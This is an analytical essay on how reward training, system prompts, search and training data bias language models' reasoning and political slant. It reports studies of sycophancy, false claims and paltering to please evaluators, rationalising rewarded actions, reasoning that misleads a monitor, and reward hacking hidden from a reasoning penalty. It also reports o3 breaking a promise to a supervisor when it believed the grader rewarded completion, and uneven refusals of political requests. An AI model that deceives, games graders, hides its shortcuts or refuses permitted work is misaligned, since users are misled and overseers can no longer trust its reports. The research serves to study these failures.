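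*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by someone who used to research the brain basis of bias, agrees that reward steers small decisions about what to think about. It also gives weight to other causes, such as people starting from different beliefs and perhaps having grounds for discounting a source from the other side. Some of the measured bias is in choosing what to read, since people pick almost twice as many items that support their view as items that oppose it. Suppose a reader picks eight supporting articles and four opposing ones from a balanced collection, and each article doubles the odds for its side. The reader ends up at 16 to 1 in favour of their own view.

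Pretraining resembles the visual cortex in Alexander's account. If a document reports mercury in a river, a model that predicted good news gets a higher loss, however welcome that news would have been. Predicting a comfortable falsehood lowers the loss only if the documents contain it.

Reward works differently, and a standard version of the training shows how. The training program maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new model and the old one. For two possible answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the best solution is

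$$\text{new log-odds of A} = \text{old log-odds of A} + \frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}.$$

This formula matches Bayes' rule, except that the difference in reward replaces the weight of evidence. Suppose a model answers "polluted" 80 percent of the time, and raters score "clean" higher by $2\beta$. After training, the model answers "polluted" 35 percent of the time, although nobody has tested the water. If the rewards depended on a test of the water, the same formula would push the model towards the truth.

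The formula describes the model's answers but not its beliefs. A language model has nothing like the protected visual cortex, because reward training can adjust the same weights that store its knowledge. Reward could therefore distort its beliefs as well as its answers, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Motivated reasoning learned from people

A model might also learn motivated reasoning without any reward. Much of its training text comes from people who reason towards conclusions they like, and predicting that text well requires predicting their rationalisations. The model could then produce the same rationalisations in its own reasoning.

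Participants in an online forum disagreed about how much of this to expect. One thought that agents built on language models would show less motivated reasoning than people do, because they feel no pride or shame and do not favour pleasant beliefs, and that only traces of human habits would remain in their language. A developer could write a script that makes the agent look for contrary evidence before any important decision. People can adopt the same rule, but they rarely want to correct their reasoning enough to follow it.

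The other participant doubted that the script would survive further training. Training the whole system would weaken the habit of looking for contrary evidence if it lowered the agent's score, and if the habit raised the score, the model should have learned it without a script. The first participant replied that developers might decide against training the whole system together because of the cost, but conceded that training on human approval would bias a model towards the conclusions its raters wanted.

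That concession matters more than the rest of the debate. Pate and colleagues found that models' answers matched those of motivated people poorly, which suggests that models do not simply copy the human pattern. However, the models they tested had no party allegiance, whereas raters bring their own preferences into training.

### How approval becomes a biased signal

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of the facts. It can arise when raters prefer answers that share their opinions. Suppose users state opinions that are right 70 percent of the time, and raters always reward agreement. A model that always agrees gets the reward every time, whether or not it knows which opinions are wrong, while a model that always gives the true answer gets it 70 percent of the time.

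Occasional random mistakes by raters would do less harm, because true answers would still win most comparisons. The errors behind sycophancy consistently favour the user's opinion, which appears in the prompt, so a model can predict them. Krestnikov's small models likewise learned false answers when those answers were predictable.

A model that agrees with a user isn't necessarily sycophantic, because the user's opinion can be evidence. The model may also follow suggestions from any source, as models did when the hint came from someone's dog. A fairer test is to present the same opinion once as the user's and once as a stranger's, and measure whether the model agrees more often when it is the user's.

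Sycophancy can also enter the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If the trainer scores only the final answer, a high score reinforces all of the preceding reasoning, including the choice of which considerations to mention. Listing mostly considerations that favour the user's view makes the model more likely to agree, so where agreement scores well, training reinforces that habit. The model then bases its answer on a selected sample, like a learner who estimates a coin's bias after being told of every head but only half the tails. The answer may follow sensibly from the considerations listed and still be biased by the ones left out.

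### Whether approval changes belief or only assertion

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what approval training changes. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. In their main experiment, a model acts as a shop assistant. It has a table of product features, while the customer sees only the prices and asks for a particular feature, such as 5G support. Across 3,600 cases, the researchers varied whether the table listed the feature as present in the cheapest product, listed it as absent or left it blank.

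The table shows how often Llama 3 8B told the customer that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded it for satisfying evaluators.

| Feature in the model's table | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Left blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Training multiplied the odds of a positive claim by about 21 when the entry was blank, 16 when the feature was absent and 6 when it was present. It was much as if training had added a bonus for positive claims in all three cases, though the increases were unequal.

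To test whether the model had lost track of the facts, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions about the feature and treated the probability it gave each option as its belief. These beliefs changed much less than its claims. They conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth, more than confused about it. For a learner, changing its claims is less disruptive than changing its beliefs, because a false belief about the product could cause errors elsewhere, while a false claim affects only the customer.

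This conclusion is broader than the evidence that belief survives. In two of the three conditions, the fact was in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. The experiment does not show how approval training affects knowledge stored in the weights, such as who won an election. The multiple-choice reply is also an output, and longer training might change it too.

Liang and colleagues summarise the gap between belief and claim in a "Bullshit Index". If $r$ is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether it claims so, the index is

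$$1 - |r|.$$

The index is near 0 for a model whose claims match its beliefs and near 1 for one whose claims are unrelated to them. A model that systematically lies also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse. Training for approval raised the index by 0.285.

The index can rise even when belief still determines every claim. For a model whose beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the index is 0.13 if the model claims a feature whenever its belief is above 50 percent, and rises to 0.48 if that threshold drops to 10 percent. The increase that Liang and colleagues found could therefore come partly from a lower threshold for claiming a feature. The trained model still claimed a feature more often when it was present than when it was absent.

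Besides making more outright false claims, the trained model did more paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. An assistant palters if it praises a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the high risk. An analysis of evaluators' decisions in the shop found that paltering had become the most harmful of four misleading techniques, doing nearly twice as much harm to the buyer as before.

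On a set of political prompts, training increased the use of the four techniques much less, by between 4.1 and 9.8 percent. Vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" increased most. The language model's labels agreed well with the majority of human judges, but the judges often disagreed with one another, so modest differences between techniques are less reliable than the large change in claims about products.

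### Reasoning towards the rewarded answer

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) examined the model's written reasoning. They trained Llama 3 8B to reason before it answered, and scored the answers but not the content of the reasoning. One setting rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. The other four rewarded one side of an ordinary choice, such as a safe option over a gamble, or a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. Each of these four also had a version that rewarded the opposite side. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every question, and training made the highest-scoring answer more likely and the lowest-scoring one less likely.

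Howe and Carroll then gave each model a prompt with written principles that conflicted with the behaviour rewarded in training. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less often and wrote more strained justifications for ignoring them. One model defended writing a racist essay by arguing that it would anger people and so help combat racism. Another had principles that favoured long-term value but chose an immediate payoff, reasoning that it might not need the later payoff.

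A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated from 1 to 5 how much the reasoning seemed to aim at a predetermined answer. One of the researchers independently rated 50 examples, and the two scores matched in 27 cases and were within one point in 46. The model's ratings rose over training in all five settings.

This result is convincing because the experiments used pairs of opposite rewards. Models justified whichever behaviour they were rewarded for, whether caution or gambling, so the subject matter cannot explain the direction of their reasoning. This resembles the test for ideological updating that reverses a study's conclusion, except that here the researchers reversed the reward.

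However, the main prompt asked the model to state what it thought was the right answer before it worked through the principles, which may have encouraged rationalisation. When Howe and Carroll instead told the models to follow the principles, the models complied more often, though compliance still declined over training in most settings. They ran each experiment once. The questions were also about what to do, so the results show that reward can distort an argument for an action, but not whether it changes a belief about a fact.

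Slanted reasoning can also mislead another model. Howe and Carroll used an untrained copy of Llama 3 8B as a monitor, first showing it the principles and the answer, then adding the reasoning. As training progressed, the monitor more often caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the same answer after reading the reasoning. Gemini made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases. Reasoning can mislead a monitor even when it accurately records how the model reached its answer, because the reasoning itself can be biased.

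### Penalising what the model writes

A developer who finds such reasoning might penalise it directly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident, when a penalty meant for reward-hacking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) presents results from a small training run that did not contribute to any production model, so they do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Words associated with reward hacking became 61 percent rarer in the model's reasoning, but features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

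If the total number of hacks also grew by 26 percent, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. The penalty changed what the model wrote about its shortcuts far more than how often it took them. In a similar run, described in the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause of the increase in silent hacks.

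The same could happen with political bias. If a developer penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned which party would benefit from a conclusion, the model might stop mentioning parties and still reach the same conclusions. A count of partisan phrases would improve, but anyone who relied on reading the reasoning would have lost a way to notice the problem. Google has not reported this for politics, but a penalty that applies only to the model's stated reasoning creates no training pressure to change anything else.

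### When the model of the world includes the grader

A model trained by reward may come to represent the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. If so, it can adapt its behaviour to what it predicts the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, as long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that aims for a high score behaves identically to one that aims to help users.

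Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They took four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that did not include safety training. They used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach one copy of each version that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the other, and to teach a second copy the reverse. The styles were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better. If both copies of a version change their style to match what they were taught the grader prefers, that version is following the grader.

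Teaching the model about only one party had not worked. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents saying that European law required a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must agree with the law, and adopted the style. When the documents describe two parties who disagree, the model cannot make that inference.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the grader's preference conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the researchers set those other parties against one another, the results changed comparatively little over training. Later versions had therefore not just become more responsive to every implanted preference.

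Another test involved honesty. According to one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demanded honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these roles. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The early version broke it 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Believing that the grader rewarded completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise in the early version and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one.

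These results come from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. Models also did not always recall the implanted preferences while working, which may explain the weak effect in some tests. Højmark and colleagues found that neither better absorption of the documents nor longer reasoning in later versions accounted for the trend. Evidence from other models also supports this trend. Reinforcement learning that led gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on unit tests raised the grader's average influence on one style choice from 33 to 86 percentage points.

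A general strategy such as "find out what the grader likes" is useful in almost any training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours such strategies. If so, adding variety would not remove them unless some tasks penalised them.

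A good world model offers no protection when the training reward favours a conclusion, because the more accurately a system represents its grader, the better it can tailor its behaviour to the grader's preferences. If the graders leaned towards one party, a reward-seeking model could learn which party it was and answer accordingly, without changing its beliefs about the economy or the last election. It might also change its answers as soon as it believed the graders had changed sides. Højmark and colleagues did not test political questions, so this is an extrapolation from their tests involving quotation marks and broken promises.

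### Finding where reward has acted

The experiments provide strong evidence that reward can bias what a model asserts, how it argues and which actions it chooses. The evidence that reward biases factual belief is much weaker, partly because few researchers have tested for it properly. They could save a model before and after reward training, then ask both copies for probabilities and bets on questions that the training never scored. If reward had changed only what the model says to get high ratings, the two copies should agree on most of these questions.

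Alexander's tax example suggests looking at how a model gathers evidence, which none of these experiments measured. An assistant that searches the web could learn to stop as soon as it finds something the user will like. Its final answer might still be a fair summary of the pages it opened, and researchers using a probe might find that it believes that answer. To detect the bias, researchers would have to record which searches the assistant makes and when it stops, and compare cases where the first result is welcome with those where it is unwelcome.

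Any of these tests can fail if the model recognises it as a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead of training the model to believe it, some models treated it as a trap. One reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that, so its answer looked loyal to users although it was meant to please the grader. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning, but they are unsure whether this will keep working as models become better at noticing such changes.

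## Slant in deployed chatbots

AI companies rarely publish their training data or the details of their reward training, so outsiders mostly test a chatbot for slant by asking it questions and looking for a pattern in the answers. Such an audit can show that the chatbot leans one way on a given set of questions, but it usually can't show why, because the lean could have entered at any of four points.

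Suppose a chatbot tells an American user that the country should abolish the electoral college. The opinion may come from its training text, if most of the writers held it. The developer may have later trained the model on answers that took that side, or rewarded such answers because raters liked them. The opinion may also come from the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the model receives before each conversation and the user normally doesn't see. Or the chatbot may have just searched the web and summarised the pages it found. The remedy depends on the cause. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but changing the training text means training a new model.

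To identify the cause, researchers must change one of these things and keep the others fixed. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) did this with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, one straight from pretraining and one after Meta's later training. Both versions answered a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The pretrained version scored within the human range on every scale except "enticing". The later version scored significantly lower on the same three scales, so the later training made the model's answers gloomier. The questions weren't political, and the comparison covers only one pair of models. Auditors of most commercial chatbots can't repeat it because few companies release the pretrained version.

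### Models from different regions

For *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models in late 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positively its description portrayed the person. The researchers also compared the descriptions with Wikipedia to exclude cases where the model had confused one person with another. They avoided asking the models for political opinions because answers to such questions can change with the wording.

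The researchers used 61 tags to mark the causes each person supported or opposed, then averaged the ratings by tag for each combination of model and language. The dimension that best separated these combinations ran from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism and accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. The next accounted for 11.3 percent and mostly concerned attitudes to China. Western models rated people associated with equality, minority groups and human rights more favourably than other models did. American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

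These results show that models from different regions portray the same people differently, but they are weaker evidence that the creators' ideology is the reason. YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, so Russian text probably makes up much of its training data, and it could lean towards Russian views even if nobody at the company intended this. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, is better evidence of the creators' influence because it was a clear outlier when prompted in French and Spanish, though it is only one small model.

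The scores are also relative. Buyl and colleagues measured each group against the average and did not assume that any position was neutral, so a model in the middle of their chart is only typical of the models they tested. Because each model rated its own descriptions, a low score could mean either a harsher description or a stricter rater.

### Censorship in Chinese models

Developers in China have a documented reason to intervene. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before release. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu tested four Chinese models and five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics, most of them about people and events that the Chinese government is known to censor.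 They asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses missed every key part of the correct answer, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models.

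Some of the bad answers avoided the subject. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship was that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law", with no mention of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Another answer disputed the question, stating that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. A third described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

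### Lacking a fact or withholding it

The answer about Liu could come from a gap in the training data. Censors have kept a great deal off the Chinese web, so a model trained mostly on Chinese text may have almost no information about him. It could also have had that information and then learned in later training not to answer truthfully, in which case it may still represent the facts accurately even though its answer is wrong.

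Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English. All the models refused more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. They take this as evidence that gaps in the Chinese training text can't be the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that had never learned about Liu would fail in both languages. Facts can also carry over from one language to another, as they did when Slocum's team implanted claims in English.

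Second, they looked separately at 30 less sensitive topics, which a censored Chinese search engine still covers. The Chinese models refused far less often on these, so they were not simply worse at answering questions or more reluctant to talk about China. But a model is least likely to have learned about the topics that censors remove from the web, so ignorance would produce much the same pattern.

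The refusals are stronger evidence than either comparison. A model that has never encountered a dissident's name has no basis for treating it as sensitive. If a model reliably refuses to discuss that person but answers questions about obscure officials, it must have learned something about the dissident, though perhaps only that the name is off limits. The timing also suggests that regulation played a part, since the version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the 2023 rules and refused least. But that is only one model, with academic origins, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

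Researchers could test for hidden knowledge more directly. They could ask a model why there was an empty chair at the 2010 Nobel ceremony in Oslo, which it can answer only if it has learned that the winner was in prison. They could also use multiple-choice questions, as Liang and colleagues did to test their shop assistant's beliefs about its products. The most decisive test would be to fine-tune a copy of a model with public weights to answer frankly about subjects unrelated to China, then ask it about Liu. A correct account would show that the model already had the information, because the new training never mentioned him. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it lacked the information, because the training might not have made it frank about China.

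### Requests to criticise rulers

A developer can also censor a chatbot with a filter outside the model that blocks answers after the model has written them. Running the model on another company's servers rules out such a filter. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek, this way. The board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about speech on its platforms. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), which is an Associated Press story, and Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) both describe the study.

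The board compared five countries that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five places that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In March 2026 it sent seven kinds of request, all in English and from Australia, about four leaders or institutions in each place. It used the same short system prompt, switched off the cloud companies' optional filters, and collected 13,524 responses. The table gives the share of requests that the models refused.

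| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or a satirical poem | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or joke about it | 94% | 92% |

Claude Sonnet 4 produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts at each, but refused all five times for Xi Jinping. In one refusal it said it couldn't criticise Xi "or any other political leader", which its other answers contradict. The Oversight Board warns against relying on a model's explanation of its own refusal, which is itself another output. Refusals also varied widely between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the flyers and poems about permissive places and 30 percent of those about restrictive countries, while Grok 4 Fast refused none at all.

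The board fixed the standing instructions and removed the filters, so the difference most likely comes from training, though the board could not tell whether the cause was the original text or the developers' later work. This raises the possibility that models are spreading the effects of repressive speech laws beyond the countries that passed them. Taiwan doesn't fit that explanation well, because it has strong speech protections but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests for critical material about Taiwan, compared with 47.5 percent for the other permissive places. The models may be reacting to how contentious a place is in their training text, and speech laws are only one reason a place becomes contentious.

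The models may instead have refused because the request could endanger the user. The flyer request began by mentioning a protest in the country, which suggests that the user may be there, and someone caught with such a flyer in Thailand could go to prison. Models refused to write flyers more often than poems. When they advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often cited the danger and seldom praised the government. They were also more likely to say that users should support permissive governments than restrictive ones. The slant is therefore in what the models will help a user write, and they don't seem to have absorbed a favourable view of repressive rulers, which would be closer to what Waight and colleagues found when they asked about China in Chinese.

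With only five places in each group, any other feature the restrictive countries share could also explain the gap. Repeating each request many times doesn't rule out those explanations.

### Grok as a natural experiment

Most developers deny wanting their chatbots to lean left or right. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, has been unusually open about wanting to move its chatbot, Grok, away from what Musk sees as the liberal bias of its competitors. Musk describes Grok as "truth-seeking". Grok's history is a rough test of how far a developer can shift the leanings a model gets from its training text.

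One method of shifting Grok's slant was to change its standing instructions. Humphreys (2025), in *It's Silly to Expect AI Will Be Shorn of Human Bias*, quotes reported instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July 2025 updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion.

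That same month, Grok posted antisemitic messages and xAI changed the instructions again. The programmer Simon Willison reproduces a new line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Evidently Grok had been using its owner's opinions to guide its answers. xAI also told Grok not to trust web pages about its identity, after it gave its surname as Hitler. Both faults seem to have come at least partly from Grok's search results.

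Researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Both Republicans and Democrats perceived this slant, though Republicans thought it was stronger. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, written by one of the researchers, adds that people judged Grok the most left-wing of the models.

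In February 2026 xAI began releasing Grok 4.20, which Musk promoted as "BASED" (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). In June the Washington Post tested a later version, Grok 4.3, and five other models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper took its questions from the Stanford and Dartmouth study and asked for answers of at most 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results for each model.

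| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya (from Gab, a right-wing social network) | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still took a purely left-leaning position more often than a purely right-leaning one.

### Why Grok still leaned left

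One explanation is that models learn a slant from their training text that is hard to change afterward. Companies with very different aims ended up with models that lean the same way, including Gab, which advertises Arya as built on "conservative principles". The Decoder suggests that Grok was trained on the same data as its competitors, or even on their outputs. If so, xAI was using later adjustments to try to undo what the model had learned from trillions of words.

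The other explanation is that xAI steered Grok only weakly. Chen and colleagues reversed GPT-3.5's leanings with a small set of partisan answers, so a developer that wants a conservative model can probably get one. xAI's known instructions were much milder. "Distrust the media" and "think independently" don't name a position on taxes or health care, so a model could follow both without changing its conclusions. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments, in line with Musk's public position. The Decoder infers that someone intervened on that topic, which would mean that steering worked where xAI applied it.

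The measurement also has problems. The published percentages fit a set of 30 questions, and if the test used that many, Grok and Claude differ by a single answer. The 30-word limit leaves little room for a second point of view, though Gemini included one 93 percent of the time. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how people use Claude, and OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the results. The newspaper asked every question five times and found that the balance of arguments stayed fairly stable. But it used the developer API with its own system prompt, so it may have left out any instructions Grok receives in the consumer app.

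The second explanation fits the wider evidence better. Fine-tuning experiments show that slant is easy to change, and training text is a good explanation only of the slant a model starts with. Grok's case can't show which explanation is right, because xAI changed the model, its training and its instructions together, and there is no unaltered Grok for comparison.

### The same chatbot on the ballot

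Four months after the Post's test, a newer Grok looked strongly Republican. On 21 October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 congressional and state races. Convovo let the models search the web, told them to name one candidate without hedging, and asked about each race three times. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) analyzed the published data in *AI也有政黨傾向？*. When GPT chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97.4 percent of the time, while Grok chose the Republican 91.7 percent of the time.

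Those figures leave out refusals, 313 for GPT and 375 for Grok. With refusals included, GPT recommended a Democrat in 75 percent of its 1,437 answers, and Grok recommended a Republican in 66 percent of its 1,437. Both models often recommended candidates who were unlikely to win. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

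Like Krestnikov's paired comparisons, a forced choice shows which side a model prefers but not how strongly, so GPT's result could come from a slight preference for Democrats in nearly every race. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question, so most voters would never have seen these recommendations.

The sources that Grok found may explain part of its preference. A Christian conservative voter guide appeared in the search results for 39 percent of its answers, and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, appeared in 23 percent. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen* attributes the slant to the choice of sources and topics. But the model writes its own search queries, so an existing slant could determine what it found. A model can also read a source without its answers reflecting that source's views. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson,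 2026) traced what five models read about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok made heavy use of the New York Times.

Convovo also ran a version with search switched off, but that version also named the candidates and their parties. Grok then refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because two things changed at once and Grok hardly answered, the comparison doesn't show whether search caused Grok's Republican picks. Each request to Grok also contained about 1,240 tokens that the researchers had not written and could not read, which may have been standing instructions. A cleaner experiment would test whether the two models still disagreed when given the same pages.

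A study of a Japanese election comes closer to isolating the effect of search. Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles and asked which of eleven parties to vote for, collecting 36,300 observations. One of the models was a version of Grok that could search only the web. Stanford APARC, a research centre on Asia and the Pacific, reports that Grok's recommendations became more left-leaning when it could also search X. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on political discussion on X in the United States. The same search tool can apparently push a model in different directions in different countries.

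### What neutral means

These patterns count as bias only relative to a neutral position, and people disagree about what is neutral. One option is to treat presenting both sides as neutral. Andrew Hall, a researcher on the study of perceived slant, told the Post that people preferred such answers even to answers that matched their own party. But this approach can produce odd results. When the newspaper asked whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

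Another possible standard of neutrality is public opinion. Schaul notes that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. By that standard, though, the same answer would be neutral in Texas and biased in Norway. A third standard is the evidence. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so a model could score as left-leaning for being accurate. That may be true of a few questions, but it can't be true of whether to abolish the electoral college, which depends on values.

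Some scholars reject the search for neutrality. Buyl and colleagues cite the philosopher Chantal Mouffe, who wants many open ideologies to compete in place of one supposedly neutral view. Ceren Budak, who studies technology and political polarisation, told the Post that she worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Humphreys compares a chatbot to a flat map of the globe, which has to distort something. On the Mercator map, for example, Greenland looks about as large as Africa, which is really 14 times its size. But Humphreys concludes too much from this comparison, because anyone can still check whether a particular map gets the areas right.

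American regulators face the same difficulty. An executive order of July 2025 requires AI systems sold to the federal government to be free of "top-down ideological bias", but it treats diversity programmes as an example of bias. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a narrower rule. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the commission's concern about "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Limiting the rule to factual questions makes it easier to apply, but would exclude most of the questions in these audits.

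Broad scores can conflate error with slant. A study of four chatbots, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), found that answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time". Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error, so most of the failures must have been for bias or source selection, on which reasonable judges are more likely to differ.

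### Sites written for chatbots

Some publishers seem to write for chatbots more than for people. The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of sites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network about a third of the time. Critics suspect the network of "LLM grooming", publishing so much text that future models absorb its claims in training.

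Maxim Alyukov and colleagues disputed this later that year in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*. In their audit of four chatbots, 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to a Pravda site. They argue that the chatbots mostly found these sites when searching for subjects that reliable outlets had covered little. The two audits don't directly contradict each other, because NewsGuard tested claims it already knew the network was spreading and designed some of its prompts to draw out misinformation.

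A link to a Pravda page shows that the chatbot found the claim by searching, but the model could also have learned it in training. To check, researchers can ask the same question with search switched off. They can also use claims that first appeared after the model's training data ends. If the model repeats such a claim only when search is on, the claim came from a retrieved page.

Models could still absorb propaganda in training. A network of this kind could easily publish as many documents as Slocum's team needed to implant a claim, but they would make up a far smaller share of the training text. The attack that Alber and colleagues simulated suggests that even a tiny share can have some effect. The effect would depend partly on how much accurate text the training data contained on the same subject, and such text is probably scarcest on the subjects where a search finds only propaganda.

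Sources that aren't deceptive can also fill such a gap. In the Japanese study, a model retrieved pages from *Akahata*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and classified the site as news media. Miyazaki and Hall consider this more than a labelling error, because the line between party communication and journalism was "genuinely blurred" in the model's source material. They want policymakers to treat political neutrality and access to content as closely linked. If newspapers block chatbots while parties allow them, searches will return more party material. Learn2Discern's results suggest that a model would do little to discount it.

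## Methods that make updating harder to distort

Developers can choose a model's training text, mark where each document came from, train the model to weigh evidence better, or change what the system is built to predict.

### What filters catch

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, but developers discard nearly all of the archive. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied standard filters separately to a sample of it. Keeping only English left 28.2 percent of the tokens, removing very repetitive documents left 45.3 percent, and requiring at least two common words such as "the" or "of" left 50.4 percent. A full pipeline, which also removes duplicates and scores each document's quality, left 2.1 percent.

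None of these filters checks whether a claim is true. Quality classifiers typically select text that resembles Wikipedia or educational writing, so a well-edited press release claiming a river is clean can pass as easily as an accurate water test.

Removing duplicates does address one kind of distortion, because a learner may otherwise count copies of one report as independent evidence. *Primus* (2025), a collection of cybersecurity text, uses a common method. A program computes numerical fingerprints from each document, arranges them in groups of eight, and treats two documents as copies if they match on a whole group. The chance that one fingerprint matches is $s$, the proportion of the two documents' combined word sequences that appear in both. With $b$ groups, the chance of detecting the copy is

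$$1 - (1 - s^8)^b.$$

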